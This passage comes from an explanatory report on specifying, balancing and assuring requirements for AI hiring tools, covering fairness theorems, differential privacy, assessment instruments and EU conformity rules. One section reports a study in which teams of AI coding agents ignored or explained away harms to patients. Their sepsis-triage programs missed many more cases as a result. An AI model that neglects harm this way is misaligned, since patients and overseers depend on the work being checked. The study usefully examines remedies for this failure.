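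In the United States, recent measures focus on developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

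Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it is unclear what consequences a company would face for breaking this promise. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. These American measures cover the hiring tool's provider only if it also develops frontier models.

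### Teams of AI agents

The problem of many hands can also arise among AI agents. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others were present, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while sending everyone else home would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent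 divided it among eight coding agents.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's results on one task therefore don't predict how a team of its copies will behave on another.

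To explain the gap, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Their agents kept to their own part of the work and ignored or explained away problems elsewhere. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only four points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof, because the researchers did not control the behaviours directly. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker in the news task.

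Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. These are the average gains over the basic team in the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Gain in the share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (could be zero) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and specification together | 32 points |

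The safety lead had to ensure that the whole program met the safety goal, and could change any agent's files to do so. Telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety or having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the safety gap. Having only a lead worked better for some models than for others. Combining the lead with the written specification was the most reliable remedy in both tasks.

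All the models came from one company, and the researchers designed the tasks so that agents had to sacrifice something. The score also has no penalty for too much caution, so a program that treated every patient would get full marks. The written specification seems to have worked mainly by making agents more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test more or find more problems.

Suppose an employer's hiring tool uses one agent to read CVs, another to score them and a third to write the letters. The employer should name one agent to check the whole process, including whether the scoring agent received all six pages of a six-page CV. That agent can't answer to a court or lose its job, so the employer also has to name a person who can be held accountable.

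## When requirements conflict: fairness, privacy and accuracy

The person responsible for the applicant-ranking tool may face conflicting requirements. Better engineering resolves some of these conflicts. In others, meeting every requirement is mathematically impossible, so the specification has to state which requirement takes priority or how far each may fall short.

### Three definitions of fairness

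Three of the exact definitions of fairness matter most in hiring:

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to shortlist the same share of applicants from each group.
- Equal error rates require qualified applicants in each group to run the same risk of rejection, and unqualified applicants in each group to have the same chance of getting through.
- Equal precision requires the same share of shortlisted applicants in each group to be qualified.

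| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants who are shortlisted | 1,680 of 6,000 (28%) | 880 of 4,000 (22%) | No |
| Qualified applicants who are rejected | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | Yes |
| Unqualified applicants who are shortlisted | 420 of 4,200 (10%) | 320 of 3,200 (10%) | Yes |
| Shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 1,260 of 1,680 (75%) | 560 of 880 (64%) | No |

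Different people could cite different figures about the same tool, all of them correct. A rejected applicant from group B could cite the first row, where the ratio of 0.79 is just under the American four-fifths guideline. The employer's lawyer would cite the middle rows. A recruiter who noticed that shortlisted people from group B turned out to be unqualified more often could cite the last row, and might start to distrust everyone shortlisted from that group.

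### Why the definitions clash

Let p be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), m the share of qualified applicants the tool misses, and f the share of unqualified applicants it lets through. Then:

precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

In the hiring tool, m is 0.3 and f is 0.1 for both groups, so precision differs only because p does. Precision is 0.21/0.28, or 0.75, in group A and 0.14/0.22, or about 0.64, in group B.

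Suppose the provider tries to raise group B's precision to 75%, to match group A's. If the tool still lets through 320 unqualified applicants, it must also let through 960 qualified ones, but group B has only 800. The tool therefore has to be stricter. If it lets through the same 560 qualified applicants as before, it can let through only about 187 unqualified ones. That is 5.8% of group B's unqualified applicants, compared with 10% in group A, so the error rates are no longer equal.

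*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, and both statements were true. In the data, which came from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal precision means that the error rates must differ.

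A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its precision equal and also equalised its false alarm rates, it would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ and keep both error rates equal. The hiring tool already does this, and it suits hiring fairly well. Errors hurt qualified applicants who are turned away the most, and equal error rates mean that qualified applicants in both groups are equally likely to be turned away.

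Demographic parity, which requires equal shortlisting rates across groups, is also hard to combine with equal error rates. A group's shortlisting rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of its applicants who are qualified, m is the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects, and f is the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists. If the groups have the same m and f but different p, their shortlisting rates are equal only when 1 − m equals f. The tool then shortlists qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, so it is useless for telling them apart.

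Many tools produce a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these. They required scores to be calibrated, so that of the people in each group who score 40%, 40% are qualified. They also required qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people likewise. With the hiring tool's base rates, the proof runs as follows:

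1. Let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x the average score of unqualified ones.
2. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. For group A, this means 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3.
3. For group B, it means 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2.
4. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified applicant scores 100% and every unqualified one scores zero.

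That is perfect prediction, one of only two cases in which a tool can meet all the conditions. The other is equal base rates. If 30% of both groups were qualified, the two equations would be identical and many solutions would work. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool that very nearly meets all the conditions must be very close to one of these two cases. Going back to human recruiters wouldn't solve the employer's problem, because the proof makes no assumption about who or what assigns the scores.

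### When the labels are wrong

These calculations depend on knowing who is qualified, but in practice the label "qualified" usually comes from an earlier decision, such as a manager's rating.

Suppose group B really has 1,200 qualified applicants, the same 30% as group A, but managers marked 400 of them as unqualified. The tool shortlists 70% of applicants labelled qualified and 10% of those labelled unqualified, so it picks 560 of the 800 labelled correctly and 40 of the 400 labelled wrongly. That is 600 of group B's 1,200 qualified applicants, or 50%, against 70% in group A. An audit based on the managers' labels would still show 70% for both groups. The only warning sign would be the gap in overall shortlisting rates, which doesn't depend on the labels.

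Chouldechova raises the same problem with COMPAS. Her data include only the reoffending that the authorities caught, and in 2015 American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from another, the measured base rates are misleading.

Base rates can also be accurate and still reflect an injustice. For example, fewer people in group B might hold the certificate that the job requires because the course is expensive. Whether the employer should make up for that is a moral question that the theorems don't answer, but they do show that the employer can't avoid it by asking for a tool that is fair in every sense.

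If the true base rates are equal, the theorems' exception applies, and correcting the labels could remove much of the conflict. Kowald and colleagues mention research that traces the trade-off between fairness and accuracy to historical bias in the data, but they add that nobody knows how to produce an ideal, unbiased dataset to measure against.

### Whether better training data can fix bias

Alzubaidi and colleagues are more confident, writing in their "risk-free" review that developers can fix bias in AI by making the training data more diverse, whereas bias in people is hard to fix. But more diverse data fixes only one cause of bias in AI.

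If the training data contain too few CVs from group B, the tool may misread qualifications common in that group, and adding more of its CVs should help. If the labels are wrong, collecting more data of the same kind adds more wrong labels. The provider would need someone to reassess the old files, preferably without knowing the applicants' group. The review later acknowledges that collecting more data does not correct systematic measurement error.

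Where base rates differ, no dataset can make a tool satisfy every definition of fairness, because the proof applies however the tool was built. Developers can give some records more weight in training to bring shortlisting rates closer together. But Kowald and colleagues point out that adjusting the data this way can regulate acceptance rates and does not address other definitions of fairness. They warn that every method of reducing bias may lower accuracy.

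One advantage of software over a hiring manager is that the provider can correct the tool, run the same 10,000 files through it again, and count the results that changed.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A trained model can reveal whose data was used to train it. Models tend to make more confident predictions about files they were trained on, so an outsider can submit somebody's file and judge from the response whether it was in the training data. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. A successful attack on the hiring tool would show that a person had applied for a job, which she may want to keep from her current employer.

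Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn in this way. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model or publishing a statistic. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

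No result may be more than e^ε times as likely with her data as without it. Suppose her boss thinks there is a 10% chance that she applied, which is odds of 1 to 9. With ε = 1, the result can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72. The odds can therefore rise to at most about 2.72 to 9, which is a probability of about 23%.

| ε | Highest level a 10% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
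| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 8 | 99.7% |

With ε = 0, neither the boss nor anyone else can learn anything from the data. Changing one person's data can't affect the chances of any result, so changing everybody's data, one person at a time, can't either. A tool trained this way would not depend on its training data at all.

The accuracy lost at intermediate values of ε depends on how many people a figure covers. If the employer publishes the number of applicants shortlisted from group B, one person can change it by at most one, so adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1, the published number is off by about ten on average, which hardly matters for a count of 880 but ruins a count of 12 blind applicants.

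A specification might go further and require that nobody can infer anything about a person from what the employer publishes. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal of this kind in 1977, but Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful release of data can achieve it, because the publisher doesn't control what readers already know. In her example, somebody knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals Gross's height, even though she is not in the data. The general proof is similar. A useful release must contain something new to some reader, and one can always construct background knowledge that, combined with this new fact, reveals something about somebody.

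Leaving Gross out of the table would not have protected her. Differential privacy therefore guarantees only that contributing her data adds little to the risk she already faces. The provider can commit to a limit on that added risk by stating a value for ε, but it can't honestly promise that there will be no disclosure.

### What the trade-offs cost in practice

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested how fairness and privacy interact on one artificial dataset and six real ones, including credit, criminal justice and law school records. They applied five methods of improving fairness to several kinds of model, attacked the models to find out whose data they were trained on, and measured the results separately for each group.

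People in small groups were consistently easier to identify. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximate calculation, in which the trace a person leaves in a model is inversely proportional to the size of their group. By that estimate, someone from a group of 30 would leave a trace 200 times as strong as one of group A's 6,000 applicants. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, but it agrees with their measurements.

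Differential privacy reliably made the attacks less successful, but it also lowered accuracy very unevenly. Results stayed acceptable for some groups but fell to roughly the level of guessing for others, often the small ones. So the people who most need the protection may lose the most accuracy, just as noise ruins the count of 12.

Fairness methods did not always make privacy worse. Some reduced the privacy risk for particular groups and others redistributed it, depending on the type of model and the size of the groups. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that fairness and privacy do not inherently conflict.

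Their settings also show why a provider has to publish ε, since the words "differentially private" guarantee very little without it. They trained neural networks with ε = 8 and tried values of up to 50 for another kind of model, and such values are common in practice. At ε = 8, the formula allows an attacker to go from a 10% suspicion to near certainty. Real attacks usually reveal much less than the formula allows, which is why the protection still worked in the tests.

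*FAIRPLAI* (2025), a study of five standard datasets, found partly different results. Differential privacy again lowered accuracy, but it reduced disparities by race and had mixed effects on disparities by sex. The two studies may be more compatible than they seem, because noise can make a model treat groups more alike by making it worse for everyone. For example, a tool that shortlisted people at random would have perfect demographic parity. A provider that reports a smaller gap between groups should therefore also report the accuracy for each group.

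Explanations add another conflict. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explainable AI, methods that make explanations differentially private force a trade-off between the explanation's faithfulness, the strength of its privacy guarantee and the model's usefulness. Suppose a rejected applicant would have made the shortlist with an employment gap of 14 months. If the software adds noise to that figure, her letter might give it as 16 months, a gap that would still have led to rejection.

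The provider can avoid this particular problem. Anything software calculates from a differentially private model and the applicant's own file, without going back to the training data, keeps the model's privacy guarantee, so giving an exact "14 months" doesn't weaken privacy any further. But an attribution method that fills in missing features from other applicants' files loses the guarantee, because it goes back to their data.

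Other conflicts are also less strict than people assume. Some measures increase privacy without making the data less useful, although Alzubaidi and colleagues write that none can. For example, the provider could encrypt its stored CVs and delete the applicants' photographs, which would not change any scores if the tool never used the photographs. Measuring fairness seems to require collecting sensitive data about sex or race, but the employer can keep those answers in a separate file that only the auditor may open. The AI Act allows such processing to detect bias under strict conditions. Robustness and accuracy also conflict less often than many writers claim.

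### Finding out what people prefer

When requirements do conflict, the people a system affects may have views about the conflict. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States to each consider software for one kind of decision and choose between options that gave up some of one quality to gain another. The table shows the quality that most people put first.

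| Conflict | Prison sentences | Hiring | Mortgages | Medical insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness or accuracy | Accuracy, 80% | Accuracy, 68% | Accuracy, 75% | Accuracy, 78% |
| Fairness or hiding whose data trained the system | Fairness, 63% | Fairness, 76% | Privacy, 60% | Privacy, 54% |
| Fairness or resistance to tampering | Resistance, 60% | Fairness, 51% | Resistance, 67% | Resistance, 55% |

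In hiring, people cared more about fairness than about keeping the training data private, but with mortgages they cared more about privacy. This is good evidence against ranking these requirements the same way for all systems.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. To avoid loaded language, Bosri and colleagues described bias as software that "favors brunettes", but many people who would tolerate a preference for brown hair would object strongly to a preference for men. The fairest option also came with a "highly incorrect" chance of being hired. Many participants regarded an unfair result as an inaccurate one, so the qualities were less distinct to them than in the questions. Only about 100 people answered each question for each kind of decision.

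Before hearing about any trade-off, 76% of respondents found it acceptable for people to assess job applicants, but 44% found it acceptable for software to do so. A consultation limited to how to balance the software's faults leaves out the option of not using it.

### Ways to settle a conflict

Minimum thresholds are usually the best place to start, because falling slightly short of one requirement can compromise the others far less than meeting it in full. Full demographic parity, with the shortlist kept at 2,560 names, would move 144 places from group A to group B. If 72 of the people who lose a place and 36 of those who gain one are qualified, the tool would reject 816 qualified applicants a year instead of 780. It would also shortlist 74.5% of the qualified applicants in group B but only 66% of those in group A. Moving 11 places would raise the ratio of shortlisting rates above 0.8 and,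 at the same proportions, would add about three qualified applicants to the 780 rejected.

The provider could move those places by lowering the cut-off score for group B, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. A safer method is to look for and drop any criterion that excludes many people in group B but doesn't predict job performance.

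Another option is to rank the requirements, as the "risk-free" review attempts to do in its table of priorities for different fields. A strict ranking gives absurd results. If privacy always came first, the provider would have to set ε to zero and the tool would learn nothing. A ranking is more useful for deciding where to direct the remaining effort once every requirement has reached its minimum.

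The provider can compare whole systems by drawing a Pareto frontier. A version of the tool is on the frontier if no other version is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The figures for private training in this table are invented.

| Version | Qualified applicants rejected a year | Ratio of shortlisting rates | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Present tool | 780 | 0.79 | No guarantee |
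| 2. Eleven places moved | 783 | 0.80 | No guarantee |
| 3. Full demographic parity | 816 | 1.00 | No guarantee |
| 4. Private training, first method | 850 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 5. Private training, second method | 870 | 0.81 | 1 |

Version 4 is a better choice than version 5 because it rejects fewer qualified people, has a better ratio and is equally private. The other four versions are all on the frontier, and the choice between them can't be settled mathematically. If the specification requires at most 860 wrongful rejections, a ratio of at least 0.8 and an ε of at most 1, only version 4 passes. If the limit on wrongful rejections is 840 instead, no version passes, and the provider has to build a better tool, openly relax a limit or abandon the product.

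A frontier includes only what somebody has measured. McCormack and Bendechache found that fairness has far more developed measures than the other six EU principles. A provider that compares versions by their numbers alone could easily sacrifice human oversight if it has no measure for it. A good average could also hide poor accuracy for a small group, so the provider should check each version's accuracy for small groups as well.

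### Who may choose

Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to settle the conflicts they proved. Engineers are the right people to find out which versions are possible, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide how many qualified applicants an employer may reject for the sake of privacy.

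Legislators have barred employers from discriminating by sex or race and required them to protect personal data, and courts decide what those rules mean in disputed cases. Neither the provider nor a majority in a survey may trade these protections away. A vote among all 10,000 applicants could always favour group A, which has 6,000 of them.

The choice within those limits belongs to whoever is accountable for the result. The provider decides which versions to offer, and should show the employer the whole frontier of possible trade-offs instead of one recommended setting. The employer decides which version to use on its applicants. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, so someone with no such interest should see the alternatives before either decides.

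*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* recommends a review by technical, legal and subject experts. Such a panel would probably catch unlawful options and technical mistakes, but it might not include anyone who has missed out on a job because their CV was misread. The employer could add its works council, some recent applicants and an organisation that represents disabled people to the panel. It could then explain versions 1 to 4 to them in terms of people rejected rather than values of ε, and ask for their views. It should also tell them how well its recruiters perform without the tool.

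The employer need not follow their advice but should have to give reasons for rejecting it. The record of the decision should include the rejected alternatives, who would have been worse off under each, and in what way. Discovering that managers had been marking qualified people from group B as unqualified would be a good reason to reopen the decision.

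## Showing that the requirements are met

After choosing its requirements and settling their conflicts, a provider still has to convince other people that its system meets the requirements. Neither an employer nor a regulator can tell from a shortlist whether the applicant-ranking tool would have ranked a CV the same in another layout. Both depend on evidence, most of which the provider collects about its own product.

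### From a requirement to evidence

Nobody can test "the tool must be robust" as it stands. To turn it into evidence, the provider has to settle six things:

1. The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false.
2. The measure is the quantity that would show whether the claim is true.
3. The threshold separates a pass from a fail, and the provider sets it before the test.
4. The test is the procedure that produces the figure.
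5. The record lets somebody else check the result or repeat the test.
6. The reviewer can reject the result and gains nothing from a pass.

Here is one row for each of four requirements. The thresholds are examples.

| Requirement | Claim | Measure | Threshold | Test | Record | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Rejection letters give reasons that hold up | Letters whose suggested change would not have put the applicant on the shortlist | None in 200 | Make the change in each file and rerun it | Both versions of each file, with scores | A tester who did not build the letter software |
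| Robustness | Layout rarely decides the result | Applicants whose result changes under any of five layouts | At most 3% | Reformat and rerun the test set | Every changed result, with the software version | The employer's technical auditor |
| Human oversight | Recruiters rescue many of the qualified people the tool rejects | Qualified test files that recruiters reinstate | At least 80 of 200 | Hide test files among the real rejections | Each decision and the time it took | Someone outside the recruitment department |
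| Accountability | Someone who can change the result answers every complaint | Complaints that such a person answers within 15 working days | All of 50 | Follow complaints from arrival to decision | Names, dates and outcomes | The works council |

The oversight test is the most expensive. If only one test file in ten is qualified, as in the real pile, the test needs 1,800 unsuitable files alongside the 200 qualified ones. At three minutes a file, recruiters would spend 100 hours on the test, which costs 4,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. As the row stands, a recruiter who reinstated everybody would pass, so the employer also needs to limit how many unsuitable files are reinstated, for example to at most 90 of the 1,800.

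A pass mark must be higher than the true rate it is meant to demonstrate. A score of 80 out of 200 is consistent with a true rate as low as 33%, so an employer that wants good evidence of a true rate above 40% should set the pass mark at about 94.

The record has to include failed tests. If an inadequate tool passes by luck one time in 20, a provider that runs 14 separate tests has a 51% chance of getting at least one pass to show its customers.

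*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes a method for the early part of this work and illustrates it with a hiring platform. The method combines two existing ones, PerSpecML and AMDiRE. A team uses PerSpecML to work through 60 concerns about a machine-learning project, grouped under its objectives, users, infrastructure, model and data. It then uses AMDiRE to record each resulting requirement in one of three documents, which explain why the system is needed, what it must do and how it will work. Recruiters, data scientists, lawyers and regulators all contribute, so the team is less likely to overlook a requirement or forget who asked for it.

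However, most of the sample requirements from Villamizar and colleagues don't include a way to show that they are met. One is that each decision must come with "a plain-language explanation", which a letter saying that other candidates were stronger would satisfy. Another is only that the system must comply with the AI Act. Villamizar and colleagues present the method as a vision and have not tried it on a real project, so there is no evidence yet that it produces better requirements than a careful meeting would.

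Providers will have trouble finding an accepted measure for some requirements. Fairness has a range of accepted measures, but McCormack and Bendechache's survey of 63 publications offers mainly starting points for the EU's other six principles. A provider can often devise an adequate measure itself. For example, the one in the accountability row above requires only a calendar and a complaints log.

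### Why an average hides a failure

Suppose an assessor scores the tool from 0 to 1 on six requirements. Five of them score 0.95. Human oversight scores 0.2, because recruiters reinstate only one in five of the qualified test files. The average is

(5 × 0.95 + 0.2) / 6 = 0.825,

which the assessor rounds to 0.83. If the pass mark is 0.8, the tool passes, although at that rate recruiters would leave 624 of the 780 wrongly rejected applicants where they are.

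Without fixing the fault, the provider can raise the average to 0.875 by adding four more requirements that each score 0.95. Giving oversight extra weight helps only if it gets more than a fifth of the total. The mistake is to assume that good privacy can make up for poor oversight, which it can't do for a person whose rejection nobody checked.

A better rule gives every requirement its own threshold and fails the system if any score falls below its threshold. However, an adequate system can fail under this rule by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 74% chance of passing all six. Larger tests make these mistaken failures less likely, and the assessor can set lower thresholds for requirements that matter less.

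### Instruments for assessing a system

Several organisations have published ready-made ways to collect or organise the evidence.

| Instrument | What it does | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Asks an organisation questions about the EU's seven requirements | Free, plus staff time | Mistaken or flattering answers |
| Z-Inspection | Brings in experts from several fields to examine one system and its setting | Months of work by a team | Faults that appear after the team leaves |
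| Model and data documentation | Describes a model or dataset, its tests and its limits | Free templates, plus staff time | Whether the description is true |
| COMPL-AI | Runs benchmark tests on a language model | Free software, plus computing time | The product built on the model and the people using it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets rules for how an organisation manages AI | The standard, preparation and repeated audits | Whether a particular product works |
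| Assurance case | Argues from evidence to a claim about a system | Skilled engineers and a critic | Doubts that nobody raises |

The European expert group published its checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. More than 350 participants had commented on a draft in a 2019 pilot. Their comments helped the group revise the questions, but a pilot of this kind can't show whether answering them makes a system better.

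Markus Borg and colleagues tried the ALTAI list on a driver-assistance system in 2021 and found most of it applicable. They could disregard some questions about human agency and transparency, but a single supplier couldn't answer the broader questions about society and the environment. They asked for less repetition and for versions suited to different industries. In a 2023 review, Charles Radclyffe and colleagues pointed to the gap between high-level principles and the practical support that developers need. ALTAI is an easy way to find topics that a team has forgotten, but the team's answers still need to be backed by evidence.

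In Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues developed, an outside team assesses the AI system. The team first agrees on the scope and checks for conflicts of interest. It then works through scenarios of the system in use, identifies problems and conflicts between values, and relates them to the EU's seven requirements. Finally, it recommends how to address these problems and conflicts.

One early Z-Inspection case concerned software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a study of recorded calls, the software identified more cases than dispatchers did. In a later randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of confirmed cases, against 90.5% without alerts, a difference that could be due to chance. Zicari's team looked beyond accuracy, asking for example whether dispatchers could understand an alert and whether the software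 would work equally well for callers with other accents or languages. These are good questions, but the main reports on Z-Inspection come from people involved in it. The process is also slow. A Dutch pilot on software that maps heathland from satellite images ran from May 2022 to January 2023.

Documentation is much cheaper, but developers tend to leave out unflattering information. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those filled in least often. The same year, Jana Fehr and colleagues used 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and use to score the public information on 14 AI products for radiology with European certification. The median product scored 29% and the best 61%. The companies may have shown regulators more than they published, so these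 scores measure what a hospital or patient can check, not how safe the products are.

COMPL-AI, which researchers at ETH Zurich, INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow released in October 2024, goes furthest in making the AI Act's requirements measurable. It breaks the Act's broad principles down into technical requirements and assigns benchmarks to them. To measure fairness, for example, it checks whether a model's answers depend on a person's sex or race. Its developers tested 12 language models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

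Reuters reported at the time that models from five large companies had averaged at least 0.75 out of 1. Yet OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.46 for avoiding discriminatory output. Those models are long out of date, but a high average could also hide a low score like this in a new model. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Anka Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 widely used AI benchmarks in 2024 and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to reproduce.

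An instrument can also recommend a bad method, so its methods need checking even when it has official backing. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one method that the Forum considered faulty. These methods were the American four-fifths rule, applied outside the employment setting it came from, and SHAP and LIME, two popular programs for explaining a model's output. SHAP uses Shapley values, so it can produce the misunderstandings described earlier. The count includes tools that only mention a method, so it doesn't show that seven of the 18 give wrong verdicts.

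ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, such as its policies, responsibilities and risk assessment, rather than the AI system itself. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it follows the standard. A certified provider could still sell a tool that rejects 30% of qualified applicants, because the standard sets no limit on error rates.

The evidence on these instruments is mostly about whether people can use them and how completely they fill them in. There seems to be no good study of whether systems that went through an assessment do less harm than similar systems that did not. Until there is one, a completed instrument is best treated as a place to look for evidence.

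### A worked assurance case

An assurance case makes explicit how evidence supports a claim. Suppose the provider and employer want to show that qualified applicants from groups A and B reach the final shortlist at rates within five percentage points of each other. They need four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The label "qualified" is equally accurate for both groups | Assessors who don't know the applicants' group re-read 500 old files | They may share the managers' prejudices |
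| The tool shortlists qualified applicants at similar rates | 70% in each group | The sample may differ from next year's applicants |
| Recruiters' reviews do not open a gap | Reinstatement rates for each group | Recruiters may behave differently when watched |
| The employer uses the version that the provider tested | Version numbers in the logs | An update may have changed the settings |

The test behind the second claim covers 1,800 qualified applicants in group A and 800 in group B. The measured difference is zero, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points, which supports a limit of five points. With a tenth as many applicants, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same result would not support that limit.

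The third claim may fail. If reinstatement rates are as uneven as in the earlier example (48% in group A and 22% in group B), the final gap is nearly eight points, so the main claim is false even though the tool passed its fairness test. A checklist with separate boxes for a fairness test and human review would still have had both boxes ticked.

If the argument's four supporting claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only an 81% chance that all four are true.

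Assurance cases have long been used in industries such as nuclear power and railways, and some have failed badly. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the writers of the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and left many hazards open or unclassified. People involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

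The best protection is a critic whose job is to find the weakest step, as METR did with the eight claims in Anthropic's risk report. For the hiring tool, the critic should start with recruiters' decisions, which the provider's laboratory tests can't cover.

### Who carries out the legal assessment

Before a provider sells a high-risk system in the EU, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for establishing that the system meets the law. The hiring tool needs one, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The provider carries out the assessment itself:

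1. It checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it develops and monitors its products, meets Article 17.
2. It checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, including the Article 9 test of acceptable risk.
3. It checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

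If the provider later modifies the tool substantially, it has to go through the assessment again.

Some other systems need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. Among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve one, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Providers of these systems can still choose to assess themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which often includes an outside assessor.

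Self-assessment has some advantages. The provider knows its software best, a small firm can afford the assessment, and a firm that makes a false declaration risks penalties. But the provider wants to pass, and in hiring, hardly anyone else can spot a false pass because rejected applicants rarely learn of errors. New York City therefore requires an outside audit of hiring tools, though its law has problems too.

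An outside assessor doesn't guarantee much either if it examines the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with unauthorised industrial silicone, which it hid from inspectors. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law then in force did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits or test devices, but did oblige it to act once it had evidence of a problem (case C-219/15).

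An employer buying the hiring tool can avoid both weaknesses with a contract that lets someone it chooses rerun the tests on fresh files. This costs far less than a full audit and checks the product directly.

### One standard and a new timetable

Harmonised standards could make self-assessment more demanding by specifying what the provider has to check. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but only with the requirements the standard covers, and only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee and have missed two deadlines.

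| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | It renews the request, with a deadline of August 2025 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the amendment that postpones the high-risk rules |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect |
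| 14 October 2026 | The *Official Journal* publishes the reference to EN 18286 |
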